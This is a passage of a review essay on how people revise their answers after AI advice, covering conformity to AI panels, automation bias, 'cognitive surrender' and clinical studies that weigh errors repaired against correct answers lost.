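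In *Distinct neurocomputational mechanisms support informational and socially normative conformity*, Mahmoodi, Nili and colleagues (2022) separated the two motives more directly. Sixty people marked where a dot had appeared on a screen, rated their confidence, and saw a partner's mark. On half the trials they could then move their mark towards the partner's, and on the other half the partner could move their mark instead. Participants believed two of their partners were people and two were computers, but a program simulated all four. Some partners moved a long way towards the participant's mark and others hardly moved.

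Participants moved their answers further towards their partner's when they were less confident, whether they thought the partner was a person or a computer. They also moved further towards a partner who had just yielded to them, but only if they thought the partner was a person. Returning a favour has nothing to do with accuracy, so it seems to be a normative motive that people do not extend to computers. The experiment did not test another normative motive, the discomfort of disagreeing with a whole group.

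People yielded much more to labelled bots in *Social Conformity to Bots* (2026). In this experiment, 72 students in Heidelberg answered quiz questions and gave opinions on economic policy, then answered again after seeing the answers of three bots with faces and nicknames. They were told that the other players were bots with the decision-making abilities of average people. On the quiz, the share of possible switches towards the bots' answer exceeded the share of possible switches away from it by 63.4 percentage points. On the opinions, students moved 22.9% of the way to the bots' position. The researchers interpret the second result as mainly normative, because opinions have no right answer. But no group gave its opinions twice without seeing the bots, so some of the movement may be ordinary wavering. When the researchers later asked the students to describe the other players, 90% did not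 mention that they were bots.

The 63.4% figure can't show that people gave up correct answers, because the study does not separate the bots' right answers from their wrong ones. Students who had done worse alone followed the bots more, so many switches may have been improvements.

### Panels of AI advisors

In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) did separate right advice from wrong advice. They recruited 348 people through a Japanese crowdsourcing platform and had each make 50 two-option predictions on one of three questions: whether an American in about 1994 earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether a person at a speed-dating event would want to meet a partner again. Participants answered, read the predictions and short explanations of one, three or five AIs, and then answered again. The AIs were decision trees (programs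 that sort cases through a series of simple tests), and each was right on 35 of the 50 cases, or 70%. Participants' first answers were right 64% of the time on average.

With one AI, the switch rate was 0.54 for income, 0.33 for reoffending and 0.43 for dating. Uptake of correct advice was 0.59, 0.36 and 0.42 in the three tasks, and uptake of wrong advice was 0.51, 0.27 and 0.44. People predicting income therefore gave up about half of the correct answers that the AI contradicted. Discrimination, the uptake of correct advice minus the uptake of wrong advice, was below 10 percentage points in every task and slightly negative for dating.

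Agreement among three AIs had a much larger effect than the number of AIs. The table compares unanimous answers with two-to-one splits, in which the majority's answer counts as the advice.

| Task | Uptake of correct advice, split panel | Uptake of correct advice, unanimous panel | Uptake of wrong advice, split panel | Uptake of wrong advice, unanimous panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.46 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.79 |
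| Reoffending | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| Dating | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.68 |

In the income task, the switch rate rose from 0.44 with a split panel to 0.84 with a unanimous one. Participants gave up nearly four in five of the correct answers that a unanimous panel contradicted. This is the best evidence in these experiments that people give in too easily, because Tsuchiya and Baba recorded the first answers and knew which were right. The figures for wrong advice are less certain because they vary enormously between participants, but all three tasks show the same rise. Unanimity also did not consistently improve discrimination, which rose from 6 to 11 points for income but fell below zero in the other two tasks.

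### What one dissenting AI changes

When a question has only two options, a person who disagrees with the majority of the AIs must agree with any AI that dissents from it. The next table gives the switch rates for every kind of panel, by how many AIs disagreed with the participant and how many agreed.

| AIs against the person | AIs on the person's side | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
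| 1 | 0 | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.65 |

If the participant's own answer counts as one vote, the top three rows are ties, and in the bottom three the participant is outvoted. People switched least in the ties and most when all five AIs disagreed with them. In a panel of three, one dissenting AI turns a 3–1 vote against the participant into a tie, and it roughly halved the switch rate. In a panel of five, one dissenting AI still leaves the participant outvoted 4–2, and it made no significant difference for income.

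Tsuchiya and Baba conclude that even a single dissenting AI reduces the pressure to conform. Their results for panels of three fit that conclusion well. In panels of five, one dissenter significantly lowered the switch rate for reoffending and dating, but did not significantly lower the uptake of wrong advice in any task. For reoffending, the uptake of wrong advice was higher with a dissenter (0.50) than without one (0.42).

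People who see a second opinion that contradicts an AI may also rely less on the AI's correct advice. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, asked people to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative with an AI's help, and showed some of them a second opinion. Those people followed less of the AI's wrong advice but rejected more of its correct advice, especially when the second opinion often contradicted the AI, and their accuracy did not change significantly. It made no difference whether they were told the second opinion came from another person or another AI. When people could choose whether to see a second opinion, those who asked for it followed less of the wrong advice without rejecting more of the correct advice, but only if the second opinion usually agreed with the AI.

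### Pressure or vote counting

The order of the switch rates suggests that many participants counted votes. One of them described doing so, while others wrote that they felt they had to go along with the majority. Tsuchiya and Baba think both vote counting and social pressure played a part, but their evidence for social pressure is thin. Participants' average ratings of the pressure they felt stayed between 1.1 and 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6, and were about as high with one AI as with five. People who felt more pressure switched significantly more often in only one of the nine combinations of task and panel size, and one such result in nine tests could easily be chance.

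For 88 of the 348 participants, the three AIs on the panel had human faces, names and a conversational tone. If people switched because they feared standing apart from the group, these features should have made them switch more. Neither switch rates (e.g. 0.63 compared with 0.64 for income) nor accuracy differed significantly from those with the plain panels. So the conformity was probably mostly informational, meaning that people took agreement among the AIs as a sign that the answer was right.

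### When agreement is good evidence

The best defence of people who follow a unanimous panel is that it is often sensible to take agreement as a sign of accuracy. Suppose three AIs are each right 70% of the time and their errors are unrelated. All three are right in 0.7³ = 34.3% of cases and all three are wrong in 0.3³ = 2.7%, so a unanimous panel is right 34.3/(34.3 + 2.7) = 93% of the time. Someone who is right 64% of the time, with errors unrelated to the AIs', should switch whenever a unanimous panel disagrees with them, because the panel will be right in 88% of those conflicts. Someone following this rule will lose every correct answer that a unanimous panel contradicts but still gain a lot overall.

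The defence weakens if the AIs tend to make the same mistakes. At the extreme, three copies of one program always agree, so their agreement is no stronger evidence than one answer. The table below also includes an intermediate case, where all three AIs copy a single source on a random half of the questions and answer independently on the rest.

| How often the AIs copy one source | Unanimous panels that are right | Conflicts in which the unanimous panel is right |
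|---|---|---|
| Never | 93% | 88% |
| Half the time | 76% | 64% |
| Always | 70% | 57% |

In Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment, the decision trees had learned from the same 500 training cases, so some overlap in their errors was likely. For the income task, their figures allow a rough estimate of how much a unanimous panel's disagreement was worth. In conflicts with unanimous panels of three, participants' final answers were right 57% of the time. If the panel was right in a share p of these conflicts, then

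0.57 = 0.90p + 0.21(1 − p)

where 0.90 is the uptake of correct advice and 0.21 is the share of correct first answers that participants kept. This gives p = 0.52. The same sum for unanimous panels of five gives 0.46. These are estimates from averages across participants, so they could be off by several points. But they suggest that when a unanimous panel contradicted someone's income prediction, it was right only about half the time, and participants still switched in 84% to 88% of cases.

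That is worse than the table's figure for three identical copies, probably because people and AIs found the same income cases easy. Tsuchiya and Baba note that participants' first answers were already highly accurate where the three AIs agreed, so a person who still disagreed was less likely than usual to be mistaken. Unanimous advice from three AIs therefore did not improve accuracy in this task. Accuracy did improve after such advice in the reoffending and dating tasks, so participants were right to treat unanimity as evidence there, even though they could not tell the panel's occasional errors from its correct answers.

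Overlapping errors may also help explain why five AIs did no better than three. Compared with a single AI, panels of three raised final accuracy from about 71% to 74% for income and from 64% to 68% for dating, with no significant change for reoffending. Panels of five did not differ significantly from a single AI in any task. If the AIs' errors were unrelated, a majority vote would be right 78% of the time with three AIs and 84% with five, but that advantage shrinks as the errors overlap. Another explanation, from Tsuchiya and Baba, is that three-to-two splits confused people. Participants' accuracy did not change significantly after such splits, and in the income and reoffending tasks they ended up less confident than they had started. Each group had only about 30 people, so the experiment shows no clear benefit from the extra AIs, but it does not show that they did harm.

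Outside the laboratory, agreement among AIs is easy to produce. Tsuchiya and Baba warn that because anyone can replicate an AI at scale, several agents could form an "artificial majority" and steer people. Someone who judges an answer by how many advisors agree on it would count ten copies of one program as ten separate advisors.

### Automation bias

Even without a group, people can make mistakes through automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output against other available evidence. Researchers usually divide these mistakes into errors of commission, in which people act on a wrong instruction despite signs that it is wrong, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm. People who conform to a group know that they disagree with it, but people with automation bias may never discover a disagreement, because they rely on the machine's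 output instead of checking the evidence themselves. Experiments that ask for a first answer probably understate automation bias, since every participant has to look at the case before seeing the advice.

In *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses* (2021), Harada, Katsukura and colleagues asked 22 physicians to read 16 case descriptions and write down up to three likely diagnoses for each. Half of the physicians also saw an AI's list of ten possible diagnoses, without first recording their own. The list left out the correct diagnosis in eight cases. In those cases, 56% of these physicians' diagnoses were on the AI's list, and therefore wrong.

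But the physicians without the list often thought of the same wrong diagnoses. The difference between the groups was about 15 percentage points, and only this part can be an effect of the AI. Even that is not a count of correct answers lost, because a physician could copy a wrong diagnosis and still write the right one beside it. Most of the residents and senior physicians reported that they thought of their own diagnoses before checking the list, whereas most of the interns looked at the list soon after reading the case. The effect was smaller among the senior physicians, at less than 10 points, and was not significant. (Harada and colleagues use "omission error" for rejecting a correct suggestion, which is nearly the opposite of the usual meaning.)

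### Cognitive surrender

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) defines cognitive surrender as adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. Shaw and Nave distinguish this general readiness to stop thinking from automation bias, which they regard as a set of specific errors. In their first experiment, 359 people answered seven puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which a tempting wrong answer comes to mind before the right one. A third worked alone. The rest could consult ChatGPT, which had hidden instructions to give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation in both cases.

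People consulted the chatbot on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its correct answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong ones 79.8% of the time. People working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. With the chatbot available, accuracy was 71.0% on puzzles where its answer was right and 31.5% on puzzles where its answer was wrong. Access to the chatbot also raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, although about half of its answers were wrong.

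Shaw and Nave did not record a first answer, so the 79.8% does not measure how often the chatbot changed people's answers. The chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people tend to give on their own, and many participants would have given them anyway. The fall in accuracy is a better measure of the harm. It was 14.3 points across all the puzzles with a wrong chatbot answer, but participants consulted the chatbot on only 52.8% of these. If the chatbot had no effect on the other puzzles, accuracy fell by 14.3/0.528 = 27 points on the puzzles where they consulted it. They rejected the wrong answer on 20% of those puzzles, so at most 20% of their final answers there were right. Without the chatbot, at most 47% would have been right, so participants lost at least 27/47 = 57% of the correct answers they would have given.

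Losing more than half of the correct answers people would otherwise have given is a serious effect. But the experiment didn't record participants' answers before they could consult the chatbot, so it can't show how many worked out the right answer and then abandoned it, and how many asked the chatbot before thinking about the puzzle at all. The term "surrender" suits the second group better.

Following the chatbot also doesn't prove that someone stopped thinking. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better source can be sensible, and most people have found ChatGPT more reliable than it was under these hidden instructions. Bonuses and feedback made participants more careful. In a third experiment, with 450 people, half could earn a 20-cent bonus and learned at once whether each answer was right. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*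 reports that people rejected 42% of wrong advice with this help, up from 20%, so they still followed most of it.

A follow-up study by other researchers, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), gave people the option of not answering. When AI advice was available, they were less willing to say they didn't know, even though most of the advice was wrong and they had an incentive to be accurate. The researchers argue that the advice was too unreliable for this to be explained as sensible delegation. Judged by the results, delegating wasn't sensible, but someone who expected the AI to be as accurate as usual could still have had good reason to consult it. Replacing an honest "I don't know" with a wrong answer is also a harm, but counts of harmful revisions leave it out because the person had no correct answer to lose.

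Chatbots' mistakes have sometimes done much less damage in studies that recorded people's first answers to factual questions. In Cheng and colleagues' medical exam experiment, people gave up only about a tenth of the correct first answers that language models' wrong analyses contradicted. Those participants had medical knowledge, had already committed to an answer, and read the models' own mistakes rather than errors an experimenter had chosen because they were tempting. Any of these differences could explain much of the gap.

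## The case that changes repair more errors than they cause

Someone who gives up correct answers fairly often can still get more answers right overall, as long as they repair more errors than they cause. Many clinical researchers judge AI advice by this net change in correct answers. If doctors diagnose 65 of 100 patients correctly on their own and 74 with an AI's help, nine more patients get the right diagnosis. On this view, it matters little whether the doctors trusted the AI too much in some cases and too little in others.

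### Early consultation programs

In the 1990s, researchers were already counting how often doctors corrected errors, and how often they introduced them, after consulting diagnostic programs such as ILIAD and Quick Medical Reference. The user typed in a patient's findings, and the program returned a ranked list of possible diseases. *Enhancement of clinicians' diagnostic reasoning by computer-based consultation* (Friedman, Elstein and Wolf, 1999) tested both programs with 216 internists, residents and medical students at three US universities. Each participant worked through nine difficult cases based on real patients, listing possible diagnoses first alone and then with one of the programs.

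The correct diagnosis was on the participant's list in 39.5% of cases before participants consulted the program and 45.4% after. Participants added it in 232 cases and dropped it in 117, or about two gained for each one lost. The 117 cases were 6% of the total and 15% of the 764 in which the participant had started with the correct diagnosis. The study had no control group that reconsidered the cases without a program, so some changes in both directions may have come from reconsideration alone.

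In 2005 Johanna Westbrook and colleagues reported a similar experiment with an online system for finding medical information. Seventy-five hospital doctors, family doctors and senior nurses answered questions about eight clinical scenarios before and after using it. Their share of correct answers rose from 29% to 50%. They changed a wrong answer to a right one in 33% of cases and a right answer to a wrong one in 7%. (These figures don't quite fit together, since 29 + 33 − 7 is 55.) They lost about a quarter of their initial correct answers, but they had so few that the repairs easily outweighed the losses.

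Strictly speaking, neither experiment showed people a conflicting answer, because the first gave them a list of possibilities and the second gave them documents to read. Later studies of image-recognition programs come closer, because the program gives a single diagnosis that either matches the doctor's or contradicts it.

### A worked example from 2020

Maron, Utikal and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Dermatologists’ Accuracy*, asked 12 dermatologists from nine German university hospitals to tell melanomas from harmless moles in magnified skin images. Half of the 1,200 images showed melanomas and half showed moles, and biopsies had confirmed every diagnosis. Each dermatologist first classified a different 100 images alone, then saw them again in a later survey with their own earlier answer, the program's verdict and its confidence. They knew that the program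 had scored about 80% in earlier tests. The program is now old, but the paper gives all the numbers needed to trace the gain.

| Who was right at first | Share of images | How often the dermatologist changed the answer | Effect on accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 55% | almost never | 0 |
| Only the program | 27% | 46% | +12.4 |
| Only the dermatologist | 10% | 39% | −3.9 |
| Neither | 8% | 1% | about 0 |

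The dermatologists were right on 65.0% of the images alone. Adding 12.4 and subtracting 3.9 gives 73.5%, almost exactly the 73.6% that Maron and colleagues observed with the program's help. All 12 dermatologists improved. (They were also co-authors of the paper, so they may have taken more care than an ordinary user would.)

Maron and colleagues credit the gain to two things: the program was right more often than it was wrong, and the dermatologists could judge when to trust it. The first accounts for most of the gain. The dermatologists switched in 43% of conflicts, and the program on its own was right on 81.9% of the images. If they had switched in a random 43% of conflicts, they would have gained

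0.43 × (81.9 − 65.0) = 7.3 points

out of the 8.6 they actually gained. Their discrimination was only 7 points. With 12 participants, both rates are so uncertain that the true gap could easily be zero.

People who judge advice by whether it corrects more errors than it causes can accept all of this. The extra correct diagnoses still count even if the dermatologists got them by following a more accurate program without fully evaluating its answers. But in that case, the gain lasts only as long as the program remains more accurate than they are.

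### Ears, brain scans and Barrett's oesophagus

Three recent studies report larger or more detailed counts. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (Yi, Chae and colleagues, 2026), three professors and ten residents diagnosed 100 images of eardrums. The main question had three possible answers: a perforated eardrum, fluid behind the eardrum, or neither. The participants first answered without the AI, then answered again three months later with its diagnosis in view. They spent a median of three seconds per image in both sessions.

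The participants' first answer differed from the AI's in 499 of the 1,300 assessments. They switched in 395 of these conflicts, and 379 of those switches were to the right answer. Across all the assessments, they corrected 384 errors and changed 46 correct answers to wrong ones, so their accuracy rose from 64.1% to 90.1%. Only 13 of the 46 harmful changes occurred when the AI had disagreed with the first answer. In the other 33, the AI had given the same correct answer, and Yi and colleagues attribute these changes to ordinary wavering over the three months.

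The AI was wrong on 5 of the 100 images, which allows a rough estimate of how often changing an answer helped or harmed. Participants adopted about 85% of the AI's correct advice and gave up about 30% of the correct answers it contradicted, so their discrimination was about 55 points, compared with 7 for the dermatologists. But the 30% is based on just over 40 cases from five images. Yi and colleagues had also removed every image on which two specialists disagreed, and a wrong AI diagnosis may be easier to spot when the image is clear.

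In the second study, *Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave six radiologists the written findings from 500 brain MRI scans, but not the scans, and asked for diagnoses. Six weeks later, the radiologists reviewed the same findings again, this time with diagnoses and reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight language model released in January 2025. On average, they changed their conclusion for 128 of the 500 patients, 104 times for the better and 24 times for the worse. The net gain of 80 patients, or 16 percentage points, matches the rise in accuracy from 74.6% to 90.6%.

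These changes aren't quite the same as switching from one answer to another. A typical patient had two or three diagnoses, and Wang and colleagues counted a conclusion as correct only if all of them were right, so a radiologist could go from wrong to right by adding one diagnosis. In the harder cases, the model listed three possible diagnoses, so the radiologist could disagree with the first and still find the right one lower on the list.

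The third study had the smallest gain. In Barrett's oesophagus, the lining of the gullet has changed in a way that can lead to cancer, and early tumours are hard to see. In *Influence of artificial intelligence on the diagnostic performance of endoscopists*, Mendel, Palm and colleagues (2024) showed 22 endoscopists 96 videos of patients with the condition and asked them to say whether there was a tumour or precancerous growth and to mark where they would take a sample. The endoscopists watched every video twice, answering first without the AI and then with it for about half of the videos, and in the reverse order for the rest.

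Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, used data from the same trial to count the changes. The endoscopists corrected 91 errors and changed 31 correct answers to wrong ones, which raised their accuracy from 68.7% to 74.5%.

The abstract of that paper makes the harm look about twice as large as it was. The endoscopists started with 710 correct diagnoses and changed 31 of them, or 4.4%, to incorrect ones. The abstract gives this share as 9%, but that figure is 11 out of 122, where 122 is the number of changes in either direction and 11 is the number of harmful changes made although the AI was right.

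Roser and colleagues' tables appear to cover only the videos that endoscopists first judged without the AI. The counts add up to 1,034, which is 22 endoscopists times 47 videos, and Mendel and colleagues' percentages imply that 47 videos were in the half that began without the AI. Including the other half would have made the counts hard to interpret, because people who see the AI first have no independent first answer. In the half that began with the AI, it made no measurable difference to the non-specialists, who were right 67.5% of the time with it and 67.1% without it. The gain of about six points therefore applies only to people who answered first and consulted the AI afterwards.

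| Study | Errors repaired | Correct answers lost | Repairs per loss | Share of wrong first answers repaired | Share of correct first answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friedman and colleagues | 232 | 117 | 2.0 | 20% | 15% |
| Maron and colleagues (per 100 images) | 12.4 | 3.9 | 3.2 | 35% | 6% |
| Yi and colleagues | 384 | 46 | 8.3 | 82% | 6% |
| Wang and colleagues (average reader) | 104 | 24 | 4.3 | 91% | 6% |
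| Roser and colleagues | 91 | 31 | 2.9 | 28% | 4% |

Repairs outnumber losses in every row. In the four newer studies, people lost 4% to 6% of their correct first answers but repaired 28% to 91% of their errors. The ear study has the highest ratio of repairs to losses mainly because the AI was right on 95% of the images, while participants on their own were right on only 64%.

### Which patients lose

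Accuracy can rise overall even when it falls sharply on the cases where the AI is wrong. Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, showed 259 Swedish doctors and medical students 21 images of eardrums, first without advice and then with advice from a fictitious AI. The researchers wrote the advice to be right for 18 images and wrong for 3. They report that accuracy rose from 64% to 75%.

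On the 18 images with correct advice, accuracy rose by 16 points, from 67% to 83%. On the 3 images with wrong advice, it fell by 16 points, from 41% to 25%. Good advice helped about as much as bad advice hurt, and the participants gained overall only because there was six times as much good advice. They took up 51% of the correct advice and gave up 54% of the correct answers that the AI contradicted, so they showed no discrimination at all. (The published counts of changes give a final accuracy of 70%, not 75%, so the real gain may have been nearer 7 points than 11.)

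A child with one of those three eardrums would have been better off if the doctor had never seen the AI's advice. The usual reply is that many more children would have been worse off without it, and that doctors accept the same trade with any treatment that has side effects. This is a good reply if nobody can tell in advance who will be harmed, because every patient then has a better chance of a correct diagnosis with the AI than without it. It is much weaker if the harm falls on a recognisable group of patients, because that group is then made worse off for the benefit of others.

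Losses are sometimes concentrated in one group of cases, even when overall accuracy improves. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), a study of radiography, students became 4.4 points more accurate overall after seeing an AI's verdict and a heatmap of the image, but 3.4 points less accurate on examinations that showed disease. Their whole gain came from examinations that showed no disease.

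In a milder example from the brain MRI study, the radiologists improved with DeepSeek-R1's help on every disease except subarachnoid haemorrhage, a type of bleeding around the brain. The model sometimes mistook it for another kind of bleed, and Wang and colleagues suspect that junior radiologists copied the mistake. The totals of 104 good changes and 24 bad ones don't show this exception, so a hospital would have to count the changes separately for each disease to find it. The hospital could then warn its radiologists or hide the model's advice when they suspect this kind of bleeding.

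### Errors of unequal cost

The net count also gives every error the same weight. A patient may die if a dermatologist mistakes a melanoma for a mole, while mistaking a mole for a melanoma usually leads only to an unnecessary biopsy. Changing answers could therefore do more good than harm if it corrected one missed melanoma and caused two unnecessary biopsies, even though the net count would be negative.

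The dermatologists in Maron and colleagues' study seem to have had this in mind, because they were more willing to follow the program towards the safer mistake of calling a benign lesion malignant. Of all their switches, 72% went from benign to malignant. Some of that imbalance arose because the program classified more images as malignant than the dermatologists did, which gave them more chances to switch in that direction. Based on the published error rates, the program's answer was malignant and the dermatologist's benign on about 23% of the images, and the reverse was true on about 14%. The dermatologists therefore switched in roughly half of the conflicts in which the program's answer was malignant, and in about three in ten of those in which it was benign.

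Nearly all of the gain was in catching melanomas. The dermatologists recognised 59.4% of the melanomas alone and 74.6% with the program. They correctly cleared 70.6% of the moles alone and 72.4% with the program, a difference that could be due to chance. Among 50 of each, that is seven or eight more melanomas caught and about one more mole cleared. The net count therefore understates the benefit for anyone who considers a missed melanoma the worse error.

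The mix of cases matters as well. Half of the images in the study showed melanomas, which is a far higher share than a clinic would see. If p is the share of melanomas and a missed melanoma is V times as bad as a false alarm, the value of the change is

V × p × (rise in melanomas caught) + (1 − p) × (rise in moles cleared)

With p = 0.5 and V = 1, this gives (0.5 × 15.2) + (0.5 × 1.8) = 8.5 points, which is the ordinary net count. If only 1 in 20 lesions were a melanoma (p = 0.05) and the dermatologists behaved the same way, the net count would fall to 2.5 points, even though they would catch the same proportion of melanomas. At that same rate, with V = 20, the value would be 16.9 points.

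The mix of melanomas and moles can even determine whether the program reduces or increases errors overall. If the program had made the dermatologists 2 points worse at clearing moles, and everything else had stayed the same, the study would still have shown a net gain of 6.6 points. But in a clinic where 1 case in 20 was a melanoma, the dermatologists would have made more errors with the program than without it, and whether it was still worth using would depend entirely on V.

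This matters in practice for the ear study, which left out completely healthy ears. Most of the remaining errors were false alarms, in which participants diagnosed one of the two main diseases in an ear that had neither. Some of the professors had correctly ruled out both diseases on their own, then diagnosed one after seeing the AI's answer. Doctors in a clinic also examine healthy ears, so a count that excludes them can't show how many false alarms the AI would cause in a clinic.

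Sometimes missed diagnoses and false alarms both fall, with no trade-off between them. In Hedman and colleagues' experiment, a false alarm was a wrong diagnosis of acute ear infection, which can lead to unnecessary antibiotics. With the invented AI, participants recognised 86% of the acute infections, up from 77%, and wrongly diagnosed acute infection in 16% of the other ears, down from 18%. In the Barrett's trial, when the non-specialists saw the AI second, they found more of the growths (78.0% compared with 69.8%) and cleared more of the patients who had none (72.7% compared with 67.3%).

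### Still behind the AI alone

If the number of correct diagnoses is all that matters, a comparison of doctors with and without the AI should also include the AI working alone. In three of these studies, the AI alone was right more often than the doctors who had its help.

| Study | Doctors alone | Doctors with the AI | AI alone | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maron and colleagues | 65.0% | 73.6% | 81.9% | 51% |
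| Yi and colleagues | 64.1% | 90.1% | 95.0% | 84% |
| Roser and colleagues | 68.7% | 74.5% | 85.1% | 35% |

(The last row covers only the 47 videos that the endoscopists saw first without the AI. On all 96, the AI was right 81.3% of the time. The brain MRI study is missing because DeepSeek-R1's own score of 87.1% comes from a different set of patients and a different style of prompt.)

The net count alone favours always copying the AI in all three studies. Roser and colleagues estimate that such "blind trust" would have made about 16% more cases correct, but that estimate is too high because it includes only the gains. Copying the AI would have corrected the 165 cases where the endoscopists ended up wrong and the AI was right, but it would also have introduced errors in the 55 cases where they ended up right and the AI was wrong. The net gain would have been 110 cases, or 10.6 percentage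 points, still nearly twice what they gained by using their own judgement.

Few of these researchers want to remove the doctor, and they have good reasons to be cautious about the AI's scores when it works alone. Maron and colleagues drew their program's training and test images from the same archive, and they expect it to do worse on images from elsewhere. Yi and colleagues trained and tested theirs at a single hospital. The doctors also had less information than they would at work. The dermatologists didn't know the patient's age or history or where on the body the mole was, and the endoscopists couldn't steer the camera. Each of these differences could narrow the AI's lead in practice, though nobody has shown that they would eliminate it.

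The endoscopists accepted 36% of the AI's correct advice and abandoned 29% of their own correct answers when it contradicted them, so they ignored good advice nearly as often as bad. Keeping the doctor in charge would be easier to justify on the numbers if doctors overruled the AI mainly when it was wrong. In interviews with Roser and colleagues afterwards, the endoscopists often couldn't give a specific reason for ignoring the AI, except that its advice "did not feel right".

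## The case that people cannot tell when the AI is right

The endoscopists in the Barrett's trial were only seven percentage points more likely to take the AI's advice when it was right than when it was wrong, but their accuracy still rose by about six points. Switching at random in a third of the disagreements would have given them most of that gain, because the AI was right far more often than they were. Some researchers suspect that people usually do better with an AI mainly because the AI is better than they are, and that they have little ability to recognise when it is wrong. If so, a person who checks an AI's answers will be a weak safeguard against its errors.

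### Splitting the gain in two

A little algebra separates the part of a gain that needs no judgement about the advice from the part that does. Let R be the share of all cases in which only the AI is right, and W the share in which only the person is right. Let r be the uptake of correct advice and w the uptake of wrong advice. The bookkeeping rule for conflicts is then

gain = Rr − Ww

Across both kinds of conflict, the person switches at the overall rate

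s = (Rr + Ww) / (R + W)

Someone who cannot tell good advice from bad will switch at the rate s in both kinds. A more discerning person has an r above s and a w below it:

r = s + W(r − w) / (R + W)

w = s − R(r − w) / (R + W)

Putting these expressions into the first formula gives

gain = s(R − W) + 2RW(r − w) / (R + W)

The first part is the gain from blind switching, since R − W is the AI's accuracy minus the person's. The second part depends on discrimination, r − w, and is zero when r = w.

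For the dermatologists in the melanoma experiment, Maron and colleagues report R = 0.27, W = 0.10, r = 0.46 and w = 0.39, which makes s about 0.44. The gain is then

(0.44 × 0.17) + (2 × 0.27 × 0.10 × 0.07 / 0.37) = 0.075 + 0.010

About 7.5 points came from the AI's higher accuracy and 1 point from discrimination. (The earlier figure of 7.3 points for blind switching used the reported average switch rate of 43%.) The split was similar in the endoscopists' conflict cases, with 5.6 points from the accuracy gap and 0.8 from discrimination. The AI wrongly contradicted the endoscopists only 70 times, so the seven-point gap between their two uptake rates, which produces the 0.8, could easily be chance.

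However, people can discriminate well even when the second part is small. Participants in Yi and colleagues' eardrum study did, but this accounts for only about 3 of the 28 points they gained in conflicts. The AI was so rarely wrong (W was about 3% of cases) that even spotting every error could not have added much. To assess how well people judge advice, it is better to look at r and w directly and use the split only to explain where a gain came from.

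The first part can also involve some judgement. A person who has learned that the AI is usually better will switch more often, which raises s and brings a larger gain if the AI really is better. But this judgement is about the AI in general, and it doesn't help the person tell whether the AI is right in a particular case.

With blind switching, a person's expected accuracy falls between their unaided accuracy and the AI's. Schoeffer and colleagues prove a similar result for experiments without a first answer. If people follow correct and wrong recommendations equally often on a two-option question, their expected accuracy rises linearly with the share they follow and never exceeds the AI's. A group that is reliably more accurate than both the AI and its own unaided answers must therefore have some discrimination between correct and wrong recommendations. When the person is more accurate than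 the AI, the first part of the gain is negative, so only discrimination can produce an overall gain.

### Who is right when the two disagree

How much discrimination a person needs depends on how often the AI wins its disagreements. Suppose the question has two options, the AI is right with probability a, the person is right with probability h, and their errors are unrelated. The AI is then right in a share

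a(1 − h) / [a(1 − h) + h(1 − a)]

of the conflicts. This is easier to work with as odds. The odds that the AI is right in a conflict are its own odds of being right divided by the person's. An AI with 90% accuracy has odds of 9 to 1 and a person with 65% accuracy has odds of about 1.9 to 1, so the AI wins their conflicts by nearly 5 to 1.

| AI's accuracy | AI right in conflicts with a person who is 65% accurate | AI right in conflicts with a person who is 80% accurate |
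|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 32% |
| 80% | 68% | 50% |
| 90% | 83% | 69% |
| 95% | 91% | 83% |
| 99% | 98% | 96% |

The last few points of an AI's accuracy greatly affect how much evidence a person needs to justify rejecting its answer. Someone who is right 65% of the time should hold out against a 90% accurate AI only if evidence from the case favours their own answer by more than about 5 to 1. Against a 99% accurate AI, the evidence would have to favour it by more than 50 to 1. Few people have evidence that strong on the kind of question they get wrong about a third of the time.

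For the dermatologists and their program, the formula gives 71%, and the program was right in 73% of their conflicts. Errors are rarely unrelated in practice, because some cases are hard for everyone. For a given pair of accuracies, shared errors reduce R and W by the same amount. This makes conflicts rarer and, if the AI is more accurate than the person, increases the share of conflicts in which it is right. In the Barrett's trial, the formula predicts 72% from the two accuracies, but the AI was right in 77% of the conflicts.

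Always switching beats never switching whenever the AI is more accurate than the person, even if their errors overlap. It also beats the person's actual mixture of switching and keeping if

R(1 − r) > W(1 − w)

The dermatologists left errors uncorrected that the program could have fixed on 14.6% of images, and kept correct answers by ignoring the program on 6.1%. Copying the program every time would therefore have gained them about eight more percentage points. If they kept the same uptake rates with another program whose errors were unrelated to theirs, copying it would be the better policy once it was about 68% accurate, compared with their own 65%. When people are this poor at telling right advice from wrong, choosing when to follow the AI becomes worse than always following it once the AI is slightly more accurate than they are.

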